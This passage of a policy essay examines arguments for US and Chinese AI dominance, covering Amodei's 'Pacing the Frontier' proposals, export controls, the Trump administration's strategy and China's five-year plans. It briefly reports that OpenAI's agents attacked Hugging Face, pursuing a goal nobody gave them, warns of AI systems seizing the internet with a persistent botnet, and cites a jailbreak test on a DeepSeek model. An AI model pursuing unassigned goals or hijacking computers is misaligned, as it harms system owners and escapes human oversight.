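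The size of the hoped-for lead is also doubtful. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, published in December 2026, estimates that China is six or seven months behind the United States and would be 13 or 14 months behind if it could not closely follow American work. Following includes reading published research and reusing methods that American laboratories have already proved, and neither export controls nor distillation laws can prevent either. Stopping all of it would barely bring the United States into Anthropic's range. The rest of the lead would have to come from denying China chips, and 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* estimates that a sixteenfold advantage in compute has so far coincided with a gap of about six months.

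On safety, Anthropic argues that close competition would make companies on both sides release models before testing them properly, and make governments afraid to regulate. It reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In tests by a US government centre, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common method of getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. These results are a good reason to worry about the DeepSeek model, but they don't show that a narrow gap makes developers careless, because American developers faced the same gap and did much better.

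Anthropic rejects the word "race" because it suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good. It instead describes a continuing contest in four areas: the capability of models, their adoption at home, their distribution abroad, and political stability during the economic upheaval AI may cause. This is more careful than "whoever wins AI, wins", and it makes the claim that democracies must hold the lead less dependent on a decisive advantage.

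The rest of the paper fits this position poorly. Anthropic expects more compute to produce better algorithms, and better models to help build the next ones. It also expects a lead to attract allies who then strengthen the lead. If advantages compound like this, there may well be a point after which the other side can't catch up, which would in effect be a finish line. Without such compounding, it is hard to see why 2026 should be the "breakaway opportunity" Anthropic describes.

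### Slowing down while staying ahead

In July 2026, employees of AI companies published a letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*. In September, Amodei linked to it in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he asked the whole industry to improve its models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and that the Hugging Face attack by OpenAI's agents had shown that a large group of AI systems could pursue a goal nobody had given them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group might take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

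TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* quotes Amodei as still wanting to keep democracies' lead "as large as possible", so that they have room to slow development. He therefore wanted tighter chip controls, better protection against theft and action against distillation alongside the slowdown.

Simple arithmetic shows why Amodei wanted both. If American companies take two years over progress that would otherwise take one, and Chinese companies do not slow down, the Americans gain a year for safety research and lose a year of their lead. Amodei thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Gaining that time would use up 12 to 24 months of lead. Four months earlier, Anthropic had hoped to secure a lead of exactly that size, which is about two to four times what the United States seems to have.

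The arithmetic is probably too pessimistic, because Chinese progress depends partly on American progress. ChinaTalk compares Chinese developers to cyclists who save energy by riding close behind the leader. Suppose following saves them about six months. If American companies hold back each new model for an extra six months, Chinese companies have to wait about six months longer to learn from it, and the gap may hardly change. Limits on the compute that American companies may use would reduce their lead but probably not eliminate it.

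This supports Amodei's proposal, but it weakens the argument that he and others had used to justify speed. If much of China's progress follows from America's, an American company that hurries also helps China reach the same capability sooner. A rival would then still get there if the leader slowed down, but it would take longer, so the leader partly controls the timetable.

#### Agreement among democracies

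The first two steps of Amodei's plan are embedded evaluators and agreed limits among companies. In the third, democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. Karpf (2026) objects in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties.

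For the second step, Amodei prefers regulation of every American frontier company. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* quotes him explaining that regulation would bind even companies unwilling to cooperate. Because laws take time, he wants companies to set voluntary standards in the meantime, under an antitrust waiver. This step addresses a gap in the older argument, because a national lead gives time for safety work only if the companies that share the lead don't use that time to compete with one another.

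Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Hassabis also expressed support. Musk endorsed the call, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research itself was unlikely to slow. He thought companies could, however, withhold new capabilities from the public.

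Musk's version is very different from Amodei's, because a company that kept its best model to itself could still use it to build the next one, which is the process Amodei most wanted to slow. Withholding models would keep Chinese developers from copying them, which might protect the American lead. It would also widen the gap between a few companies and everybody else, including the voters and legislators who are supposed to oversee them.

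#### Agreement with China

Amodei describes four levels of possible agreement with China. *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express summarises them as ranging from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. The third level is a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, which he models on the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between the United States and the Soviet Union. He considers a global pause unlikely.

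SALT limited missiles, which satellites could count. As The New Indian Express points out, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where an AI is answering questions about recipes. Inspectors might measure inputs such as compute, but Amodei concedes that developers could find ways round limits on them. The difficulty of verification is a serious weakness in the upper levels of the plan. A ban on using AI to make biological weapons would also be hard to verify, but each government could want one without trusting the other very much.

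Trump refused to slow down, and Chinese state media called the proposal an attempt to preserve an American monopoly. In November, Amodei (2026) nevertheless went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing American legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He still called a pause "infeasible and undesirable" because, in his view, authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and companies can build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that companies could not build AI safely.

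The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, noted that only one of these reasons concerns China. He wanted Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant country joined it. If Amodei would accept such a pause, then China is his real obstacle, and he should put most of his effort into finding terms Beijing could accept. If he would refuse it, his case for building the technology must rest on its benefits and his confidence that it is safe, rather than on the need to keep ahead of China.

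### From "democracies" to American companies

Advocates of this argument often start by calling for democracies to lead and end by calling for the United States or its companies to lead. After the Paris AI summit of February 2025, Anthropic wrote that democracies needed to keep the lead. That October, in a statement about its relations with the Trump administration, it said it wanted to maintain "America's lead in AI". In written testimony to the Senate that December, Chhabra (2025), Anthropic's head of national security policy, recommended as large a lead as possible for the United States and its allies, then described what was critical to ensuring that American frontier developers "remain dominant". In the good scenario for 2028, all the leading laboratories are in the United States.

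Some of this difference is due to audience, since a company addressing American senators will naturally talk about America, but it still affects the argument. Anthropic holds that democratically elected governments should be responsible for AI's rules, because the political system in which people create AI shapes how they use it. On that reasoning, a French or Japanese voter whose country depends on American models may reasonably prefer them to Chinese ones without feeling that democracy has given her a say in the rules.

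Allies have some power. A Dutch firm makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, Taiwan and South Korea make many of the chips, and any government can regulate what companies sell in its market. Amodei's June plan would give allies more, including shared chips, compatible safety rules and mutual defence, but they still would not control what an American company trains. An ally that objected to a particular system could only decline to buy it or threaten to withhold supplies that its own defence would depend on.

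A further difficulty arose in September, when the heads of several leading companies said they wanted to slow down and an elected president refused. Anyone who thinks that elected governments should decide must accept that the American government did, because siding with the companies would mean relying on their judgment rather than on democracy. Amodei kept asking for legislation, which respected the principle that elected governments should decide but left democratic control dependent on laws that Congress had not passed.

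### If the leading democracy stops being one

AI that removes a ruler's need for human enforcers would do so in any country, as Amodei accepts. He warns that an army of autonomous drones might obey unlawful orders that trained soldiers would refuse, and that AI could work out the most private details of every citizen's life from data the government can legally buy. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, he argued in January 2026 that democracies should use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries.

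In June, Amodei proposed that courts and legislatures oversee autonomous weapons, and that governments not use fully autonomous ones against their own people. He also wants Congress to stop agencies from buying bulk personal data for surveillance, and anyone facing government action to have access to AI at least as capable as the government's. He worries about companies too, recalling that the East India Company took on some of the powers of a state, and he wants checks on both companies and governments.

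These proposals are sensible, but the plan doesn't make the lead depend on them. Anthropic's requests in *2028* would strengthen the American position even if Congress adopted no safeguards. Members of the proposed coalition would have to reject AI-powered repression, but each would keep full authority over its own affairs. Amodei doesn't say who would discipline the United States if it broke the rule, and the other members could hardly expel it, because they would depend on it for models and much of their defence.

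Defenders can reply that the comparison still favours democracies. China already has an authoritarian government, whereas the United States has elections, courts and a free press that would make tyranny harder to impose. This is a good reason to prefer an American lead to a Chinese one, but a much weaker reason to want a lasting lead, because the longer it lasts, the more governments will inherit it. The argument would be more convincing if the safeguards were in place before the lead was secured, or if allied governments held enough of the chips and models to restrain a leader that abused its advantage.

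### Why a rival would cooperate

Anthropic claims that the United States is most likely to have productive talks with China when it is far ahead. The claim has some force, since a government that expects to overtake its rival soon has little reason to accept limits. A government that knows it can't win may settle for safety and a share of the benefits.

But the leader must also offer something the rival wants and can trust it to deliver. Under the entente, China would give up competing in exchange for benefits from a coalition that had become too strong to resist. It would then have only the coalition's word to rely on, and would face what Patell and Guest call the "power shift problem", the risk that a stronger partner breaks its promise. China's cooperation also matters most, yet joining would require the most change from its government. Amodei would eventually welcome any country that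 met the coalition's standards, but these include renouncing AI-powered repression, and he expects the coalition to "contain and outcompete" governments that refuse. The Chinese Communist Party may see joining on those terms as giving up part of the way it rules.

Whether China would accept an agreement while it is behind depends on the kind of agreement. Even when behind, China has its own reasons to prevent terrorists from making biological weapons and to learn about AI accidents. While American export controls remained in force, the two countries set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, a step that Amodei applauded in November. A speed limit would be harder to negotiate, because if both sides agreed to slow down equally, the country that is behind would be agreeing to stay behind. The history of SALT counts against the idea that a wide lead would help secure such a limit, since the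 Soviet Union agreed to limits on its missiles after it had roughly caught up with the United States.

The New Indian Express applies the game-theory model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* to Amodei's plan. In one of the model's four situations, called Subversion, the leader pauses while the country behind sprints to overtake it. Amodei seems to fear this and tries to prevent it by limiting China's chips. In the model, however, the sprint ends when the country behind comes to expect more harm to itself from a catastrophe. By that reasoning, evidence about accidents and loss of control would do more than export controls to change Beijing's mind. The model leaves out the case of a rival that wants to sprint but lacks the chips, so it doesn't show that the controls are useless. But it suggests that Amodei should give more weight to persuading China of the danger than his essay does.

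His language may make that harder. Falcucci argues in *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* that Beijing is unlikely to negotiate after being called a "grave danger", and that both sides might agree more easily on what they stand to lose. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi supports export controls but thinks an aggressively adversarial account of China makes good outcomes less likely. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* proposes that a United Nations process develop ways to verify agreements, and that a body outside any one coalition have the power to restrict the most dangerous systems. China would find such a body easier to accept than rules written by its adversaries, though the leading country would also have to submit to it.

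Amodei could make his offer more attractive by including chips in the bargain. Chinese executives say a shortage of compute is one of their main constraints, so they would gain a lot from a gradual relaxation of chip controls in return for limits that inspectors could check. Amodei wants to keep the controls in place while the two governments talk. That protects the lead if the talks fail, but it also withholds one of the few things that might persuade China to accept a slower pace.

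## How the United States government justifies dominance

American officials share the companies' fear of China, but they can defend dominance without claiming to act for humanity. Because they answer to American voters, showing that dominance is good for Americans may be enough. Presidents have usually also claimed that other countries benefit, though they have promised those countries considerably less since 2024.

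### The case at its strongest

A state's first duty is to its own citizens, who elect it, pay for it and depend on it for their defence. No president could responsibly leave their safety to the good intentions of the Chinese Communist Party. Putting citizens first doesn't imply that foreigners matter less, just as a fire brigade that protects its own town first doesn't imply that people in the next town matter less.

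Falling behind would also be a worse mistake than overspending. If the United States spends heavily on staying ahead and AI matters less than expected, it wastes a lot of money. If it holds back and China gains a lead that keeps growing, it may never catch up. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said, "The risk of not being first is high" (quoted in Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*).

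But rushing could also cause irreversible harm, such as loss of control, so the argument works only if falling behind is the greater danger. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent evidently thinks it is, since in June he called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" in AI (Quaggin, 2026, *US ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest*). The administration's main strategy documents contain no estimate of either danger.

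Other countries can gain from American technology and protection. Japan and Poland don't have to face China or Russia alone, because the United States has promised to help defend them. American military research also produced the Global Positioning System (GPS), which President Joe Biden listed in the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) among the technologies that American security institutions pioneered to gain "a decisive edge". People all over the world now use GPS free of charge. But until 2000 the American military deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate than its own, and China and the European Union both built their own satellite systems to avoid depending on GPS.

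### From global benefits to "the American people"

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, chaired it. In its final report in March 2021, the commission warned that the United States was not prepared to defend itself or compete in the AI era. It wanted American chipmaking to stay at least two generations ahead of China's and described the competition as one of values as well as technology.

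Biden's memorandum of October 2024 was more specific about what others would gain. Biden's White House argued that American leadership "confers global benefits" because it allows like-minded parties to reduce accidents and misuse together, stop the unchecked spread of digital authoritarianism, and prioritize vital research. For Biden, success required the United States not only to have the best technology but also to lead in developing "effective global norms" and take part in institutions based on international law and human rights. A foreign government could therefore point out that the United States had failed by this standard, even if it had the best technology.

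Trump abandoned that test. His January 2025 order still connected American dominance with "human flourishing", but in July three of his officials, Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio, narrowed the promise to Americans. They wrote in the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) that winning the AI race would bring "human flourishing, economic competitiveness, and national security for the American people". The phrase "for the American people" might apply only to national security, but the officials also listed what AI would enable Americans to discover and promised a higher standard of living "for all Americans". The plan presents allies as fellow winners and as customers who should build on American technology.

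The plan describes more modest benefits from dominance than its language suggests. Trump's epigraph calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", but the officials argue only that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. (The government's AI home page, *AI Action Plan*, replaces "military" with "security".) Such an advantage would be large and profitable but need not be decisive. The officials also compare the contest to the space race, but losing the race to the Moon did not stop the Soviet Union from launching satellites, space stations and missiles for two more decades.

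A few of the plan's proposals would clearly help other countries. The officials want laboratories that make genetic material to screen their customers, so that nobody can order the ingredients of a dangerous pathogen, and they want allies to adopt the same checks. This would make people everywhere safer if it worked, and it doesn't require any country to dominate another.

#### The Genesis Mission

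In November 2025, Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy programme to train scientific AI models on federal research data and use AI agents to test hypotheses and automate research. The White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) compares the mission "in urgency and ambition" to the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb.

The two efforts have little else in common. The Manhattan Project was a secret effort to build one weapon. Trump gave the Department of Energy 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges in fields such as nuclear fusion, biotechnology and critical materials, and asked for annual reports that include publications. Trump's effort is also separate from the Manhattan Project for general AI that, according to Common Dreams (2026), a congressional commission recommended in late 2024.

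The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent for lasting dominance. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, four years after the United States. The project also gives allies reason for unease, because Congress cut off Britain's access to American atomic secrets in 1946 even though British scientists had worked on the bomb.

In his order, Trump said little about sharing the mission's results abroad. He wrote that the mission would harness advances in computing "for the benefit of our Nation". He also told officials to arrange research partnerships so as to "maximize public benefit" and, "to the extent appropriate", to look for international collaboration that would support the mission, but he did not promise collaborating countries a share of any discoveries.

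#### "Military AI Dominance"

The Department of War (2026), as the administration calls the Defense Department, issued an AI strategy on January 9. Secretary Pete Hegseth opened it by quoting Trump's sentence about dominance and human flourishing, under the heading "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance". He didn't mention flourishing again, and gave his purpose as making American forces "more lethal and efficient".

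Hegseth ordered seven projects. In one of them, Swarm Forge, elite units and technology companies look for new ways of fighting with AI. Another, Agent Network, develops AI agents to support decisions from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", the process of finding and striking a target. A third, Open Arsenal, is meant to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". Hegseth also wanted the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, under contracts that permit "any lawful use", a demand that later led to a dispute with Anthropic.

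A defender of the strategy could say that strong armed forces deter wars and that people flourish in peace. This argument is plausible, and it applies to allies as well as Americans. But deterrence requires only enough strength to make an attack a bad idea, and an adversary that feared domination might become more dangerous.

Hegseth's attitude to risk is harder to connect with anyone's flourishing. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". By "alignment" he may have meant whether AI systems do what people want, or only whether offices agree with one another. Either way, he told officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war", which favours speed before anyone has examined a particular system. He also expected military AI to remain a race "for the foreseeable future". If he is right, no victory will allow the department to slow down, and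 its reason for accepting extra risk will persist.

### Denying China chips or selling American technology to the world

The administration has two theories of how the United States would win. According to the denial theory, the country with the most compute wins, so the government should keep advanced chips from China. The Action Plan therefore proposed chip features that reveal location, closer monitoring of countries through which smugglers might send chips, and new controls on the components of chipmaking machines.

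According to the diffusion theory, the country whose technology everybody else uses wins. Each foreign customer pays for more American research, trains its engineers on American tools and gets used to American standards. Rubio took this view in a White House (2025) announcement, saying the plan would ensure that the world "continues to run on American technology". The same day, Trump signed the *Executive Order on Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (White House, 2025), which offers federal financing for exports of American AI.

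The Action Plan combines the theories by allowing sales of American chips, models and software to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance" but not to adversaries. This division works well enough for a sale to Japan, but in other cases the theories imply opposite policies.

| Decision | Denial | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Sell China a good chip, though not the best | Refuse, because the sale adds to China's compute | Sell, because Chinese developers will otherwise use Huawei's chips |
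| Equip a large data centre in a third country | Restrict, because Chinese companies could rent it | Equip it, because the country may otherwise buy from China |
| Let anyone download a leading American model | Refuse, because Chinese developers could download it too | Allow it, because people may otherwise build on Chinese models |

The government has shifted between selling American technology to China and denying it. In July 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC that he wanted to sell China enough to get its developers "addicted" to American technology. In January 2026, his department began to consider applications to export Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip, case by case, according to Cybernews' *China gained access to advanced AI chips, US intel chief says*. On November 16, it moved back towards denial by restricting remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, over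 the objections of two Chinese ministries (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)). The new rule addresses the overseas rental that Anthropic had complained about in May.

That month Clayton also confirmed that, on the facts alleged in an indictment, China had obtained advanced chips despite the controls. He told CNN that Americans should be "so proud" that every country wants their technology. Under the denial theory, China's obtaining the chips was a failure of enforcement, but Clayton treated it as a success for diffusion.

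Selling China weaker chips would work as a compromise only if the chips were good enough to keep Chinese developers from switching to Huawei but too weak to help them catch up. Such chips may not exist. The first condition is easier to meet if Huawei's chips stay poor, but then Chinese developers have few alternatives, and the diffusion theory gives less reason to sell to them.

#### Dependence on someone else's AI

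China can spread its technology too. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) describes a November 2026 report by Republican committee chairmen in the House of Representatives on American companies' use of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. According to the report, 60% of American usage in August on OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to different AI models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. American models cost up to 30 times as much for the same amount of text. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its own model on a Chinese one.

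OpenRouter isn't a reliable guide to the whole market, because its figures exclude both companies that run downloaded models on their own machines and those that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. The price difference is harder to dismiss, and it is a problem for the diffusion theory because customers who can choose may prefer a cheap model that is good enough. The House report recommends that the United States develop its own open-weight alternatives, a proposal Uren applauds. The Action Plan had also encouraged them, while calling on the government to stop adversaries from "free-riding" on American innovation. It is hard to see how the government could do both, since adversaries can download open-weight models too.

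In *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (House Select Committee on China, 2026), the chairmen accuse Beijing of deliberately trying to make the world dependent on China, which is close to what Lutnick and Rubio wanted for the United States. American officials can answer that depending on a democracy is safer. That is a real difference, but a company that has downloaded a Chinese model can keep running it whatever Beijing decides, while one that rents a closed American model over the internet can lose access overnight.

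### No to global control, yes to talks with China

On September 13, 2026, the day after Amodei called for the industry to slow down, a reporter asked Trump about the idea at a golf tournament in Ireland. According to Common Dreams, Trump replied that the United States was ahead of China and should stay there because "Whoever wins AI wins." Later that month, he told the United Nations General Assembly, "We reject the globalist scheme to control AI", and claimed to be ahead of China "by a lot" (Republic World's *Goodbye AI, Hello Super Intelligence*). ChinaTalk estimates the lead at six or seven months, which makes his claim seem overstated.

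Trump told the assembly that he preferred the term "superintelligence", and on September 29 he ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in many official documents, as STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) reports. American officials who now speak of winning super intelligence may therefore mean ordinary AI products. The new name makes winning sound more decisive, although it doesn't change the technology.

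After several companies signed the voluntary White House Accord, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Clayton on October 4. Its job is to keep America in the lead and to "protect the interests and improve the lives of all Americans" (quoted in Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*). Other members come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office. They have 120 days, until around early February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the government should do. They are to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and companies.

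Meanwhile, Trump had begun discussing the same risks with China. At a summit in Washington in late September, he and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House announcing it as a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and China's State Council confirming it as an "AI Dialogue".

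If American AI agents broke into a Chinese power company by accident, a hotline could keep Beijing from mistaking the break-in for an attack. But an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* pointed out that the hotline's usefulness would depend largely on what counts as an incident and who answers at each end.

The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). This would go well beyond the understanding Biden and Xi reached in 2024, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. The Chinese state news agency gave a vaguer account, in which Xi called for cooperation to keep AI "under human control"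 without mentioning weapons. Hegseth's strategy can be consistent with Bessent's version if an officer approves each strike, but an officer under orders to treat speed as decisive may have little time to consider the decision.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told The Straits Times that Trump's confidence in America's lead "gives him more leeway" to approve such talks. This supports Anthropic's claim that the United States can negotiate more productively when it is ahead. But Chan thought an AI arms control treaty was very unlikely for the foreseeable future, and nothing announced so far would slow either country down. Trump can accept the dialogue and still reject global control, because a hotline gives nobody authority over American AI.

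### Can dominance benefit everyone?

American officials give several explanations of how American dominance could benefit all other countries, even though a country is dominant only if others are not.

American officials' first justification is that other countries join the American alliance voluntarily. A government that buys American AI presumably expects to gain from it. But the Action Plan also asks allies to adopt American export controls and not to "backfill", which means selling China what American companies may not sell it. If allies refuse, the plan recommends secondary tariffs and the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends American controls to goods that foreign companies make with American technology. A Dutch or South Korean manufacturer could lose a large market because of a decision made in Washington. Its country may still be better off under American protection, but it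 would be joining the alliance on terms it didn't choose.

Trump replied at the United Nations that AI could be "bigger than the industrial revolution, bigger than the internet", and that global control would stifle it. If he is right, too much regulation would hurt people everywhere. This supports rapid progress but not American dominance, because a patient in Kenya benefits from a new drug whichever country's AI discovers it. To justify dominance, Trump would also have to show that China would share less than the United States, but Chinese companies are currently the ones giving many of their models away.

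Protection from authoritarian power is a better justification, especially for people in places such as Taiwan and Lithuania. Biden made this argument and also accepted some responsibility for norms and institutions. Trump's officials still emphasize competition with authoritarian states, but they treat most international AI rules as burdensome regulation or openings for Chinese influence. That leaves the protected countries with fewer ways to object if American policy turns against them.

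Quaggin reports that Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called America the "superhero" of the contest and China the "supervillain". Mast also said that whether AI creates a hero or a villain "depends on the actions that are taken". On that view, other countries benefit from American dominance only while American governments behave well.

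## How China and other governments justify their AI programmes

While American officials fear that the wrong country will win the contest over AI, Chinese officials say that no country should win it, because a country with a monopoly could hold back all the others. China also plans to lead the world in AI by 2030, and it isn't obvious that this goal is consistent with its opposition to a monopoly.

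### Every country's right to develop AI

China's case begins with development. If AI will transform medicine, farming and industry, a country that can't get chips or models may stay poor through no fault of its people. Indonesians and Nigerians had no say in whether Washington should decide who may buy advanced chips. On this view, a government that holds back another country because it distrusts that country's political system wrongs the people who live there, even if it sincerely believes it is protecting itself.

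Xi Jinping made this argument part of China's diplomacy in October 2023. In the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), Beijing said all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, "regardless of their size, strength, or social system". The mention of "social system" directly answers the argument that democracies must hold the lead. Beijing also opposed technological monopolies, "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development, and "unilateral coercive measures", by which it evidently meant American export controls. It wanted developers to share AI on open-source terms and the United Nations to discuss creating an international institution to govern AI.

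These rights belong to states, which is the main weakness of the case. Beijing asked developers to protect privacy and avoid discrimination by ethnicity or belief. But it also asked AI suppliers to obey the laws of whatever country they sell to, and it opposed using AI to interfere in other countries' "social systems". A government that used AI to watch its own citizens could cite both principles in its defence. "AI for all countries" is therefore a different promise from "AI for all people", although Chinese officials tend to use the two phrases interchangeably.

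In July 2025, three days after the White House published its AI Action Plan, Premier Li Qiang presented a Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai. He warned that AI could become the preserve of a few countries and companies, and proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. A year later Xi Jinping announced its creation. *Riding the wave of innovation* (Xiong, 2026), a profile of Xi's policies for the state news agency Xinhua, calls the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization a "public good". It could well help poorer countries get models, training and data centres, but it is more doubtful that it could ever restrain China, because China started it.

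China's best evidence for its good faith is the number of powerful models that Chinese companies let anyone download. In a commentary translated for ChinAI's *Runaway Tech Capital AI vs. Socialist Open-Source AI?*, the editors of the Beijing Cultural Review treat this as a difference between two systems, contrasting America's "runaway tech capital" with the "human-centered" approach of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The free models benefit their users, but they are weaker evidence about the system that produced them, because a company that is behind loses less by publishing its work than a leader would, and gains customers it could not otherwise reach.

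### The goal of leading by 2030

Six years before the Initiative, China's cabinet, the State Council, had written about AI in a very different tone. In DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) of the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, the first paragraph gives one of the plan's purposes as "to build China's first-mover advantage". The State Council set three targets:

| Year | Position in the world | Core AI industry, in yuan |
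|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the most advanced countries | Over 150 billion |
| 2025 | World-leading in some technologies and applications | Over 400 billion |
| 2030 | The world's primary AI innovation centre | Over 1 trillion |

The State Council's reasons resemble those given in Washington. It argued that other developed countries were already making AI a major strategy for competitiveness and security, so China had to "firmly seize the strategic initiative". It admitted that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. It expected AI to help with an ageing population, pollution, overworked courts and national defence. It also expected AI to detect changes in "group cognition" and psychology early enough to help maintain social stability, a use that resembles the automated repression Anthropic has warned about.

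The Chinese government's goals in the plan are mostly national, like those in Trump's order on American dominance. It hoped for the "great rejuvenation of the Chinese nation" and promised the rest of the world only "ever more contributions to the development of global AI".

If the danger is that one country will monopolise AI, China has a good reason to catch up with the United States but not to overtake it. The State Council's plan therefore needed a separate argument for leadership, and it argued that leadership is good for China. Leadership of this kind still falls well short of a decisive advantage. Several countries can have world-leading technology at once, and although only one can be the "primary" centre of innovation, Silicon Valley has been that for software for decades without giving the United States control over everyone else.

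China's later plans put more weight on using AI than on inventing it. In its "AI+" initiative of August 2025, the State Council set targets for smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030. A headline target for spreading AI agents through factories and hospitals makes much more sense if officials think AI is like electricity, with the gains going to whoever puts it to work, than if they think the first country to build superintelligence will win everything.

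### One phrase about general AI

In March 2026 China adopted its 15th Five-Year Plan, which runs to 2030. DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) notes that it is the first such plan since the United States and its partners restricted China's access to advanced chips. Only one phrase in the plan could be cited as evidence that China is racing to AGI. After encouraging innovation in AI agents, robotics and other fields, the plan says China should explore paths for developing *tongyong rengong zhineng* (literally "general artificial intelligence").

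Trivium China's *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* translates the plan's term as "general artificial intelligence" and calls this the first explicit reference to AGI in a major Chinese national policy document. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* warns that the Chinese words don't necessarily carry the connotations of the English "AGI". A participant in an online discussion, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, says the term has been in Chinese plans since 2017 and probably means general-purpose AI, a system that can do many jobs rather than just one. If so, both the 2017 and 2026 plans could use the term without aiming at a machine that matches people at everything.

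Even in the stronger translation, "explore paths" is a cautious instruction. Trivium China reads it as a sign that Beijing isn't convinced that scaling up models with current methods is the only route to more general AI. Another participant in the discussion thought the planners probably didn't understand the subject, because they gave it less than half a sentence in a 140-page document. That may be true, but planners who understood AGI might also choose not to base a national plan on a technology nobody has built.

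The rest of the plan focuses on industry. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* finds that Beijing prioritises broad deployment over a focus on the frontier alone. In *China's next five-year bet on AI*, Rebecca Arcesati, who studies Chinese technology policy at the research institute MERICS, expects a big bet on robots, humanoids and similar systems. She adds that Beijing doesn't regard AI as just another general-purpose technology, so the comparison with electricity has limits.

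China is still ambitious. Its planners promised "extraordinary measures" to support leadership in AI, quantum technology and other advanced fields, according to MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026). Meicen Sun, a researcher quoted there, recalls that five years earlier Chinese policymakers mainly wanted not to be too far behind the United States. If the leadership later decided to pursue AGI, self-reliance in chips would also help that project as much as it helps car factories.

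Chinese companies can pursue AGI or superintelligence without the state naming either as a goal. DeepSeek has long described AGI as its goal, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called superintelligence the ultimate aim. The official plans are therefore a poor guide to what Chinese laboratories would build if they could, although they are good evidence of what the state is funding. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that the American account of a race may rest on misconceptions about China's priorities. The plans support that argument insofar as they do not call for a state-led sprint to superintelligence, but they also support the American claim that China wants to lead the world in AI.

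### What China has said about military advantage

On December 13, 2021, China submitted a position paper on military AI to a conference on the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty that limits weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Ambassador Li Song called it the first paper of its kind under the convention (Xinhua 2021). The paper does not renounce military advantage in AI, though people sometimes cite it as if it did.

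In its *Position Paper of the People’s Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs asked countries, "especially major countries", to be prudent with military AI and to "refrain from seeking absolute military advantage". In the next paragraph, it assumed that states would keep "developing advanced weapon systems and enhancing their legitimate defense capabilities", but asked them never to use military AI to start a war or pursue hegemony. A country could follow this advice and still try to become stronger than its rivals, but not so strong that they couldn't resist.

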